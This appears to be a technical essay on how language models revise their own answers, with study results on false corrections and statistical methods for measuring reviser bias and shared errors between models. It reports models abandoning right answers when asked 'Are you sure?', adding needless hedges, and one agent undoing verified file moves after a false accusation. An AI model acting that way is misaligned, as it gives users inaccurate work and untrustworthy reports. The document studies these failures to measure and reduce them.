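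According to TechTalks' *LLMs can’t self-correct in reasoning tasks, DeepMind study finds* (2023), Huang and colleagues argued that a good prompt already draws out about the best answer a model can give, and that a request for review acts as an extra prompt that may pull the model away from that answer. A year later, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that models could improve their answers to general tasks by prompting themselves for feedback. Some earlier successes had relied on the correct answers to guide revision, and others had started from weak first prompts that left easy mistakes to fix. They concluded that feedback was the bottleneck, because models could often use good feedback but could not produce it.

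Newer models do better, especially where they can check an answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their own answers with greedy decoding and no outside help. They reported repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. Dividing these by the shares of wrong and right first answers gives r and f:

| Task | Model | First answers right | Right answers spoiled (f) | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Change in accuracy (points) |
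|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 0% | 74% | +18.0 |
| Hard reasoning, open-ended | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38% | 25% | 24% | +5.2 |
| Hard reasoning, open-ended | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 0.5% | 9% | +1.4 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 38% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 77% | 12% | +2.5 |

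In the logic task, a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check, and none of the five models changed more than a few right answers to wrong ones. The last row shows that the change in accuracy is a poor measure of false corrections. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. Some of those were probably lucky guesses.

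The stronger Gemini model corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers than the weaker one, perhaps because its remaining mistakes are hard for it to detect. Its accuracy still rose because it changed almost none of its correct answers to wrong ones. For a developer with a strong reviser, a low rate of spoiling correct answers (f) therefore matters more than a high rate of fixing wrong ones (r).

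Many revisions are made without a source to check them against, and false corrections can then be common. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), models corrected transcripts produced by a speech recogniser. When the models had only the text, they changed between 13 and 32 per cent of the error-free transcripts. When they also had the recording, they changed between 1 and 3 per cent. Some of these changes affected only spelling, and two of the three collections had few error-free transcripts. In one case, the model without the recording changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

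### The wrong answer and the habit behind it

If the developer samples the revision about Mars again, the reviser might give three moons, four, or one. The number varies, but each of these revisions comes from a critique that found a fault where there was none, and each states its number as fact. A false correction can therefore be random in its content, while the reviser's tendency to find faults and its confident tone are systematic.

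Fine-tuning affects wrong answers and confident wording differently. Suppose that of 100 revised answers to similar questions, 76 are right, 24 are wrong in different ways, and 95 express no doubt. If the student model can generalise across these revisions, greedy decoding will favour both the right answers and the confident wording. On a rare fact, where other revisions cannot help, the student may then give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

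Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Refining Over Resampling* that the content of wrong corrections is partly random. They had small open models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem, put every solution through four rounds of critique and correction, and took the most common final answer. Some corrections repaired a solution and others spoiled it, but the vote suppressed false corrections that affected only a few of the eight. On a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4 per cent with a vote among unrevised solutions and 58.0 per cent among revised ones. Revision used much more computation, so the comparison does not show that revising is the most efficient way to use it.

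Other evidence suggests that the content of false corrections is often less random. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, about 38 per cent of the runs that never produced a working program repeated the same wrong program for all ten attempts. The figure was about 49 per cent when the model could see its full history of attempts. These were failed repairs, not false corrections, but they show that asking a model to try again does not guarantee a different mistake. Repeated sampling did not guarantee one on Tan and colleagues' trivia and science questions either. A reviser may also favour whatever sounds most plausible, as the change from "hair" to "hearing" suggests. On a yes-or-no question, all false corrections are identical because there is only one wrong answer.

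### Readiness to find a fault

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." GPT-4o changed 11.3 per cent of its right answers, DeepSeek-R1 7.9 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 58.8 per cent. All nine models they tested were less accurate after the follow-up.

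Changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always corrects it, so r is the share of wrong answers that the model changes. The reported accuracies imply that GPT-4o changed about 29 per cent of its wrong answers and 11 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of 2.6. It could tell them apart to some extent, but because 84 per cent of its first answers were right, the ratio had to be above 5 for the changes to raise accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B changed about 67 per cent of its wrong answers and 59 per cent of its right ones, so whether an answer was right had little effect on whether the model changed it.

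To find out why, Zhang and colleagues traced how strongly Llama models favoured the right answer at each layer of the network. In Llama-3-8B, "Are you sure?" had almost the same effect as "You are wrong." They also removed parts of the conversation and measured how much each removal changed the probability of the final answer. When a model overturned a right answer, the request to reconsider had usually influenced it more than the original question had. Repeating the question after the request lowered GPT-4o's rate of overturned answers from 11.3 to 6.0 per cent, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 58.8 to 52.8 per cent.

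A revision pipeline sends much the same request after every answer, so if a model tends to treat that request as a sign of error, the tendency affects the whole revision set. The tendency also appears in editing. In *CLFEC* (2026), a test of error correction in Chinese professional writing, DeepSeek-V3.2 with one method of supplying reference material made 1.15 edits per 100 characters in error-free passages, compared with 0.72 in the reference corrections for passages with both language and factual errors.

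In one word game in Stav and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to give a one-word clue that would lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, it replaced its clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The models in the study rarely revised so often, and Haiku 4.5 did not do so on the other tasks. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that makes few changes on one kind of prompt will make few on another.

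The rest of the pipeline also affects the rate. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material written by another model, it broke 100. Extra context that might help the model fix a faulty program can therefore lead it to break a working one.

Models can also be too slow to find faults in their own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. The "blind spot" is

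1 − (share of own errors corrected) / (share of user's errors corrected)

A model that corrects 80 per cent of the errors in a user's message but only 28 per cent of those in its own answer has a blind spot of 65 per cent, which is the relative drop in its correction rate. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models could correct many of these errors but did not check for them without the added word.

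This result fits the high rates of overturned answers, because in both cases whether the model looks for a fault depends on the cue. Tsui used only answers that contained errors, so finding a fault was always right. The same cue after a correct answer could lead to a false correction, and a revision pipeline supplies a cue whether or not the answer is correct.

These studies scored answers without measuring how confidently the models worded them, so there is less evidence about the assured tone. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that further passes do not justify more confidence. If all of a model's critiques share the same blind spots, repeated critique can make the model more confident without adding independent evidence. The instructions also affect the tone, since asking a model to satisfy a critic can produce hedging instead.

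### Training on answers or on whole exchanges

A developer can train a student model on a false correction in two ways. One is to leave out the first answer, as in Constitutional AI, so the student learns only the wrong statement, such as that Mars has three moons. The other is to include the whole correction trace, which contains the prompt, the first answer, the request to revise and the revision. The student then learns how to respond to such a request, including when to abandon an answer.

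In the example with 100 answers, the traces would contain 8 changes from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, so two thirds of the changes that affected accuracy would be false corrections. A developer who looked only at the final answers would find 76 per cent of them right and miss the false corrections.

Removing the false corrections does not solve the problem. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, collected traces from Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics and fine-tuned the model on several selections. One selection contained only successful repairs. Another paired wrong answers with separately written right ones. The researchers also tried adding traces in which a right answer stayed right. The rates in the last two columns follow from their counts:

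| Training | First answers right | Right after revision | Right answers spoiled (f) | Wrong answers repaired (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| Successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| Successful repairs and kept answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| Wrong–right pairs and kept answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
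| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

Training on the successful repairs made false corrections slightly more common, even though every trace ended with a right answer. A likely reason is that the first answer was wrong in every trace, so changing it was always the right response. Adding examples in which the first answer was kept greatly reduced false corrections but also halved the repair rate. When such examples were added to the wrong–right pairs, the model no longer changed any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

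Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on very few examples can reduce how often a model overturns its right answers. They took cases in which a model had done this, rewrote the last turn so that the model kept its right answer, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four such traces and the GPT models on ten. False corrections on yes-or-no questions fell to zero, but Llama-3.1-8B then repaired only about 2 per cent of its wrong answers, down from 67 per cent, so it had mostly learned to repeat its answers. GPT-4o still repaired about a quarter of its wrong answers.

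The change carried over to tasks outside the training data. The share of working programs that GPT-4o broke when revising them fell from 21.9 to 7.0 per cent. If ten traces can teach a model to keep its answers on other kinds of task, a few false corrections in a trace dataset might teach it to abandon them, though the researchers did not test this.

Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning because supervised training on traces failed in two ways. The model learned to make few or no changes. It also learned to repair mistakes in the saved first answers, which came from the original model, but became worse at repairing its own new mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model practises correcting the answers it currently gives.

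Ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the model to write a good first answer and leave it unchanged. The researchers therefore first trained the model to improve its revision while keeping its first answer close to the original model's. They then trained both answers together and gave the revision a bonus proportional to the change in correctness. If a right answer earns 1 and the bonus is twice the change, the revision earns 3 for repairing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −2 for making a right one wrong. The resulting model was the only one in the table whose revisions improved accuracy by more than 2 points.

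*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure of supervised training. The researchers inserted artificial errors into worked solutions and trained models to notice and correct them, but not to produce them. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks. When a model did catch a mistake of its own, it often repeated it.

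A model can get better at answering without getting better at judging when to change its answers. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward only single answers, first-answer accuracy rose to 61.8 per cent, higher than with their full method, but revision then lowered it to 59.4 per cent. Supervised training on prompts and final revisions likewise gives a student no practice in deciding whether an answer needs to change. If that student becomes the next reviser, it may start with more right answers but still be too likely to change them. Each false correction is also harder to offset when first-answer accuracy, a, is higher.

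## Measuring revision errors against trusted answers

A developer who has trusted answers for a few hundred prompts can find out which kind of error dominates in a revision set. The prompts should be a random sample from the set, because the average error and the spread of the errors depend on the mix of prompts. The developer averages the errors with their signs, has the reviser revise each answer several times, tries to predict the errors from the prompts, and gives the reviser answers that need no changes.

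### Signed errors on named features

The developer first lists the features to score. For each feature, reviewers average the signed errors (the revision's score minus the trusted answer's score) over the whole set and then over each kind of prompt, because opposite biases on different kinds of prompt can cancel in the overall average.

Mean absolute error measures how large errors are, but not whether they share a direction. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 short answers out of 100 and compared their scores with the average rating from nine people. LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a mean absolute error of 27.7 points and were 23.0 points too high on average. Overestimates made up nearly all of that error, 25.4 of the 27.7 points (half the sum of the two figures). For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 18.6 and 9.5, so overestimates made up about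 three quarters of the error.

Splitting the results by kind of text can show where a bias applies. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) asked three commercial models to improve 300 personal stories. Contractions such as "can't" became 31 per cent rarer overall. They fell sharply in transcripts of speech, less in Reddit posts, and hardly at all in written recollections, which were more formal to begin with. These figures compare the revisions with the originals, so they measure change, which is an error only if a good revision would have kept the contractions.

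The number of prompts limits how precisely the developer can estimate a rate. The 95 per cent margin of error for a rate p measured on n prompts is about

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is largest when p is 50 per cent, and reducing it to 5 percentage points then takes 385 prompts. For a rate near 20 per cent, 246 are enough. The size of the revision set hardly matters. For a set of only 10,000, the number of prompts needed falls from 385 to 370. But if the 385 prompts are divided equally among five kinds, each kind has only 77, and its margin can be as wide as 11 points.

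The formula is unreliable for very small groups. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of repeated runs on a coding benchmark, cites evidence that such intervals fail on small benchmarks. If 12 legal prompts produce no bad revisions, the formula gives a margin of zero, although a true error rate of 20 per cent would produce the same result about 7 per cent of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0 to 24 per cent here.

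### Repeated revisions of the same answer

With one revision per prompt, the developer cannot tell whether an error would recur. Suppose the reviser rewrites the answers to 200 prompts five times each, and the 1,000 revisions contain 0.6 more hedges than the trusted answers on average. The variance splits as follows:

1. The variance among the five revisions of the same answer, averaged over all prompts, is 0.9. This is the within-prompt variance.
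2. The variance of the 200 prompt averages is 0.48. Each average still contains some noise, with a variance of 0.9/5, or 0.18. Subtracting this leaves a between-prompt variance of 0.3.
3. The intraclass correlation, which is the between-prompt share of the variance, is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25.

The standard error of the mean is

√(0.3/200 + 0.9/1,000) = √0.0024 ≈ 0.049

The average excess of 0.6 is therefore about 12 standard errors from zero, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.50 to 0.70. This reviser almost certainly has a systematic bias towards hedging.

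The correlation alone would not have revealed it, because adding 0.6 to every count changes neither variance. A correlation of 0.25 might even suggest that the errors are mostly random, since three quarters of the variance comes from differences between draws.

A model's scores can be highly repeatable and still have a large systematic error. In Tiwari's test, LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3 per cent of the answers the same score all three times, but its scores were 23 points too high on average.

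More prompts usually improve the estimate faster than more revisions of the same prompts. With the variances in this example, the standard errors would be:

| Prompts | Revisions per prompt | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.077 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.049 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.035 |

Each additional prompt needs a trusted answer, whereas another revision for an existing prompt needs only scoring. But repetition helps less when the correlation between runs is higher. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for different models, so five runs would be worth about 1.5 independent runs at the lowest correlation and 1.04 at the highest.

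The developer should subtract the trusted scores before splitting the variance, because only the variation in the errors shows where a reviser goes wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 55.3 per cent of the variance in a model's scores lay between questions, but some of that may reflect real differences in the quality of the answers.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random variation, which shrinks as researchers add items, prompt wordings or repeats, from the effects of fixed choices such as the model, temperature and scoring method, which do not average out. A thousand revisions from one pipeline therefore give a precise estimate of that pipeline's bias, but the bias might differ at another temperature.

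The between-prompt variance of 0.3 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.55, nearly as large as the average bias, so a useful next step is to check whether the bias depends on the type of prompt. For example, if half the prompts were medical and averaged 1.0 extra hedges, while the rest averaged 0.2, the difference between the two groups would account for 0.16 of the 0.3.

### Bland–Altman analysis

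Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare a new instrument with a trusted one. They usually use Bland–Altman analysis, which the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman introduced in 1983. The systematic review *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* found that 85 per cent of the studies it covered used this method.

For each item, the researcher subtracts one measurement from the other and plots the difference against the average of the two. The mean difference is the bias. The limits of agreement are

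mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

and should contain about 95 per cent of the differences. In the hedging example, the standard deviation is √1.2, or 1.10, so the limits are −1.5 and 2.7. The average bias is well established, but a single revision could have one hedge too few or nearly three too many.

The limits are estimates too. *Psychometric Properties of the Japanese Version of the Motor Activity Log*, a study of a questionnaire about arm use, gives the standard error of each limit as √(3s²/n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences. With one revision on each of 200 prompts, each limit in the example would have a margin of about 0.26.

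The method assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal curve and that their mean and spread are the same across the whole range. The plot helps to check these assumptions. Suppose a reviser gives every answer two caveats, whether the trusted answer has none or four. The average difference could be zero, but the points would slope downwards, from +2 when the trusted answer has no caveats to −2 when it has four. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* warns that a single mean bias is not meaningful when the differences change with the size of the measurement.

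Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, applied the method to scores written by models. Four models and three instructors graded 1,200 exam answers about Linux commands, each worth at most 1.25 points. With the instructors' scoring guide in the prompt, the models compared with the instructors as follows:

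| Model | Correlation | Average error, ignoring signs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.888 | 0.100 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.867 | 0.124 | −0.039 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.850 | 0.132 | −0.016 |
| GLM 5 | 0.845 | 0.126 | −0.051 |

All four models were slightly too strict. Claude's grades correlated with the instructors' better than GPT's did, but its bias was more than twice as large. This is possible because a constant difference doesn't affect correlation. A grader who scored every answer 0.1 points below the instructors' grade would still correlate perfectly with them. Without the scoring guide, the biases were larger, ranging from −0.057 to −0.093, so a developer who uses a model to score revisions should probably give it explicit criteria.

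Reports of bias should state which score was subtracted from which. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model scored the relevance of search results about 0.28 higher than people did, but it also calls the bias negative and gives limits of about −2.1 and 1.62. The midpoint of those limits is −0.24, which would make sense if the researchers subtracted the model's scores from the people's.

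The bias can also vary with the kind of item. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) found a larger bias and wider limits for search queries that resembled many others than for isolated ones.

### Predicting errors from the prompt

Reviewers may not think of every kind of prompt that matters. To look for others, the developer can mark each revision as right or wrong and train a simple classifier to predict the mark from features of the prompt, such as its length, its topic, and whether the user states an opinion. The developer then tests the classifier on prompts held out from training. Closely related prompts must all go in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier could succeed by recognising them.

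If the classifier does better than chance on the held-out prompts, the errors follow some pattern. The developer can judge this by the AUC for ranking prompts with wrong revisions above the rest, where 0.5 is chance. With 40 wrong revisions and 160 right ones, luck alone typically moves the AUC by about 0.05. A result above 0.60 is fairly strong evidence of a pattern, but a weak pattern with a true AUC of 0.55 could easily go unnoticed. The developer can check the result by shuffling the marks many times, repeating the whole procedure each time, and counting how often the shuffled data give an AUC at least as high.

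If the classifier does no better than chance, this shows only that this classifier found no pattern. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled five responses from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 5,694 safety-test prompts. For 4,923 of the prompts, none of the five was unsafe, but 790 of these prompts produced an unsafe response at least once in a further 150 attempts. The researchers used only the first five responses to train several classifiers, then had each one pick the riskiest tenth of the 4,923 prompts:

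| Ranking method | Later failures found, relative to random choice |
|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 times |
| Logistic regression | 1.63 times |
| Boosted decision trees | 2.54 times |

Logistic regression and the decision trees used the same information about the prompts. The failures were quite predictable, but a developer who tried only prompt length would have found nothing useful.

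The prompt may also predict only part of the pattern of errors. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), a classifier that used only the question predicted one kind of answering failure with an average AUC of 0.649, compared with 0.780 for a detector with more information. Asking the model to rate a question's difficulty may not add much. Zhang and Martinez found that these ratings explained less than 15 per cent of the excess variation in errors for four of the six models they could compare.

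Zhang (2026) used features of a model's first answer to predict whether revising it would help. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* covers 29 open models. On yes-or-no reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising only the answers that a classifier selected raised it to 86.0 per cent. On a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but revising only the selected answers left it at 56.1 per cent. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on separate data.

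A classifier can predict that a revision will be wrong without identifying the direction of the error. For example, it might learn that revisions of long calculations often go wrong, even if each contains a different mistake. To find errors that share a direction, the developer can have the classifier predict a particular fault, such as an added hedge. The test can also miss a systematic error that the signed average would reveal, such as the needless apology that appears in a fifth of revisions whatever the prompt.

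### Revising answers that are already right

The last step measures how readily the reviser changes answers that need no revision. The developer runs first answers that agree with the trusted ones through the usual pipeline and records how often the content changes and in which direction. The first answers should be the model's own, because models may treat mistakes in their own text differently from the same mistakes in a user's message, as Tsui found.

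Suppose the reviser changes the content of 30 out of 200 correct answers, or 15 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. It adds a caveat in 24 cases, removes one in 3, and replaces a correct fact with a wrong one in 3. If it were equally likely to add or remove a caveat, a split at least this uneven between additions and removals would occur in only about one in 20,000 such tests. The direction of the changes is therefore much clearer than their exact rate.

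The measured rate at which models revise right answers into wrong ones varies widely. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this to 7.5 per cent of its right answers to difficult questions under one correction method and 4.5 per cent under another. In Zhang's study of 29 models, the rate ranged from 1.4 to 19.1 per cent across six combinations of model and task that the study describes in detail.

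The test has to use the pipeline's own instructions, because their wording affects the result. In the same study, 11 models revised the same first answers under five instructions. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under a neutral one. More forceful requests to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

A false accusation can lead a model to undo work it has already checked. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol correctly moved six current data files, then read notes wrongly stating that it had previously approved incorrect file locations. The model checked both sets of files and confirmed that the ones it had moved were current, but still redirected the records to the outdated copies. The accusation can also come from a model's critique. Tanveer describes a reviewer that used a mistaken argument about circles to reject 17, the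 correct answer to a geometry problem. The solver then changed its answer to 7.

Including answers known to be wrong shows whether a reviser can tell right answers from wrong ones or is just reluctant to change anything. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used pairs of programs, one correct and one with a bug. Five models judged whether each program met its requirement. In one condition they gave only a verdict, and in another they also had to explain any rejection and write a fix. Requiring the explanation and fix raised the average rejection rate for correct programs from 41.9 to 60.7 per cent, while the share of buggy programs accepted fell only from 11.5 to 7.9 per cent.

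When a model wrongly rejects a correct answer, its revision does not always damage the answer. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and ran their proposed fixes. Of 406 edits to programs labelled correct, 335 still passed the tests, and the other 71 (17.5 per cent) failed or did not run. Developers should therefore count unnecessary changes separately from harmful ones. Unnecessary changes may still matter for training if they show a consistent preference, such as for longer answers.

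### Testing many features at once

A developer who tests enough features will find some apparent biases by chance. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, about one test in 20 gives a false alarm when there is no bias. Scoring 13 features on six kinds of prompt requires 78 tests, which would produce about four false alarms even if the reviser were unbiased.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the biases that the developer reports. The developer first calculates a p-value for each of the m tests, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no bias. The developer then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and reports the biases with that p-value or a smaller one. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, with the other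 five above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the developer reports only the first three biases, although five p-values are below 0.05.

van Nuenen used this procedure on 13 features of style in each of three models' revisions. All 39 changes passed, and every feature moved in the same direction in all three models. Telling the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32 per cent but left most of their directions the same.

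A bias can be statistically clear but too small to matter, so the developer should decide in advance how large a bias would justify changing the pipeline. Farrag chose 5 percentage points before the main experiment. Asking for explanations and fixes raised the rejection rate for correct programs by 5.4 points, with an interval from 4.0 to 6.7. Because the interval extends below 5, the increase was clearly above zero but may not have reached the threshold.

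### Errors in the trusted answers

The measured bias is the reviser's bias minus any bias in the trusted answers. If a reviser adds 0.6 needless hedges on average, and the model that wrote the trusted answers adds 0.5, the measured bias is 0.1. Using more prompts would reduce the random error in that figure, but the figure would still understate the reviser's bias by 0.5.

Farrag's experiment shows how much faulty labels can distort the unneeded-revision test. The released test code for one benchmark defined its checks but never ran them, so it passed all 533 programs labelled correct and also 252 of the buggy ones. Farrag audited the labels with stronger tests, then compared disputed programs with their written requirements. The share of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected fell each time:

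| Labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| After the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After checking disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The rows cover somewhat different programs, and the first averages them differently, so better labels do not account for all of the drops. The figure in the last row may also be too low, because Farrag looked hardest for faults in programs that the models had rejected. Even so, many apparent false corrections were responses to real bugs.

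Checking only the disagreements misses errors that the reviser and the trusted answers share. In one of Farrag's cases, the reference program in the stronger test suite had the same defect as the program it was meant to check, so the two agreed. A developer should also recheck a random sample of cases in which the revision matches the trusted answer, preferably with people or sources that had no part in writing either. Statistical models can estimate the errors of several imperfect sources together, but only under assumptions about how those errors are related.

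Agreement among people does not rule out a shared bias either. The nine raters in Tiwari's experiment had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which makes their average rating very stable, but it would be just as stable if all nine were too harsh.

### Biases that nobody scored

Checking a list of features can reveal only the biases someone thought to include. One way to find others is to train a classifier to distinguish revisions from trusted answers, then examine which features it relies on. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used a similar approach to compare original scientific writing with versions that a model had modified. Punctuation and grammatical structures such as adverbial clauses were among the most useful features for telling them apart. The modified texts also had longer words and more words such as "enhance" and "highlight".

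Another way is to represent each text as a point in a space of meanings, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, and measure the shift from each trusted answer to its revision. If the shifts are equally long and point in random directions, the average of n shifts will be about 1/√n as long as a single shift, or 5 per cent as long for 385 pairs. A much longer average is a sign of a common bias, but someone has to read the pairs that moved furthest in the common direction to find out what the bias is.

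Reading can also reveal errors that are hard to list beforehand. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. A Claude model asked only to correct the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it dropped the "perhaps". If reviewers find several such reversals, they can add reversals to the list, but they should measure the rate on new prompts, because the rate on the prompts where they first noticed the error is likely to be too high.

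## Detecting shared errors without trusted answers

Trusted answers take labour to produce, so a developer may rely on agreement instead, keeping a revision if the reviser produces it repeatedly or a second model approves it. This filters out many random errors, because two revisions seldom contain the same random mistake. But when two models share a systematic error, their agreement looks the same as agreement on a right answer.

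*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shows that accepting answers a model gives consistently can let many errors through. In 77 per cent of its runs on GPQA science questions, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of 50 samples, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was that consistent in only 62 per cent of runs, and 36 per cent of its consistent answers were wrong. Checking answers against another company's model can also miss errors. In an exploratory comparison, the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

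A reviser is especially poor at judging its own revisions. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, had six models check answers that were all wrong. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more often than other models', even after the researchers adjusted for each checker's leniency and for how readily checkers accepted each model's mistakes.

### When two models accept the same false claim

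Agreement hides fewer errors when the models are accurate and their mistakes rarely overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put this into a formula for two models that judge the same claims. False agreement, FA, is the share of false claims that both models accept. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

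FA = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5 per cent of the time. This overlap can reach at most 5 per cent, when the less accurate model makes every mistake the more accurate one makes. Even then the correlation is only 0.69, because the less accurate model also accepts false claims that the other rejects.

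At a correlation of 0.28, false agreement would be 2.3 per cent, and the less accurate model would miss nearly half of the other's errors. A developer who knows only the two error rates therefore can't tell whether the less accurate model catches most of the other's errors or none of them.

### A guaranteed minimum

Using the formula requires labels, because someone has to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a "consistency floor", a minimum for false agreement that needs no labels:

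1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" goes with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two".
2. Have both models judge each statement separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both models accept both statements. One of the statements must be false, so both models have accepted a false claim, whichever one it is.
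4. Divide the count by the number of pairs. Each pair contains exactly one false claim, so false agreement must be at least this high.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true statement. The rate of false agreement is then 10 per cent, and the floor is a lower bound of 6 per cent on that rate.

The other four shared errors remain undetected. If both models accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and reject "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", their answers are wrong but consistent. The same answers would be right if sixty-one were larger than seventy-two. The answers alone don't distinguish these cases, so no calculation can raise the lower bound without some assumption about which statements are true.

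There is no useful maximum either. Suppose that in 84 of the other 94 pairs, including those four, both models accept exactly one statement in common. Without labels, false agreement could be anywhere from 6 to 90 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, in pairs. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with linear probes, the simple classifiers trained on a model's internal features. The table shows how much of the false agreement the floor certified on the four datasets where they could construct opposites:

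| Source of the judgment | Simple facts | Questions about a passage | Whether one text implies another | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Models' answers, adjusted for a bias towards "yes" | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probes | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The first row looks impressive mainly because models that say "yes" too often frequently contradict themselves. After the researchers made the models say "yes" only as often as the probes did, the floor was much lower. A model that gives consistent answers to opposite questions would have a floor near zero however many errors it shared with another model, so a low floor is not evidence that a pair of models is safe to rely on.

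Across five datasets, the adjusted answers had a false agreement rate of 13.3 per cent and the probes 9.1 per cent. The probes did better because they made fewer mistakes, not because their mistakes were more independent. For a typical pair of models on the three harder datasets in the table, between 8 and 37 per cent of what both models' adjusted answers accepted was false, while the floor was only 2 to 11 per cent.

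Pairing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them.

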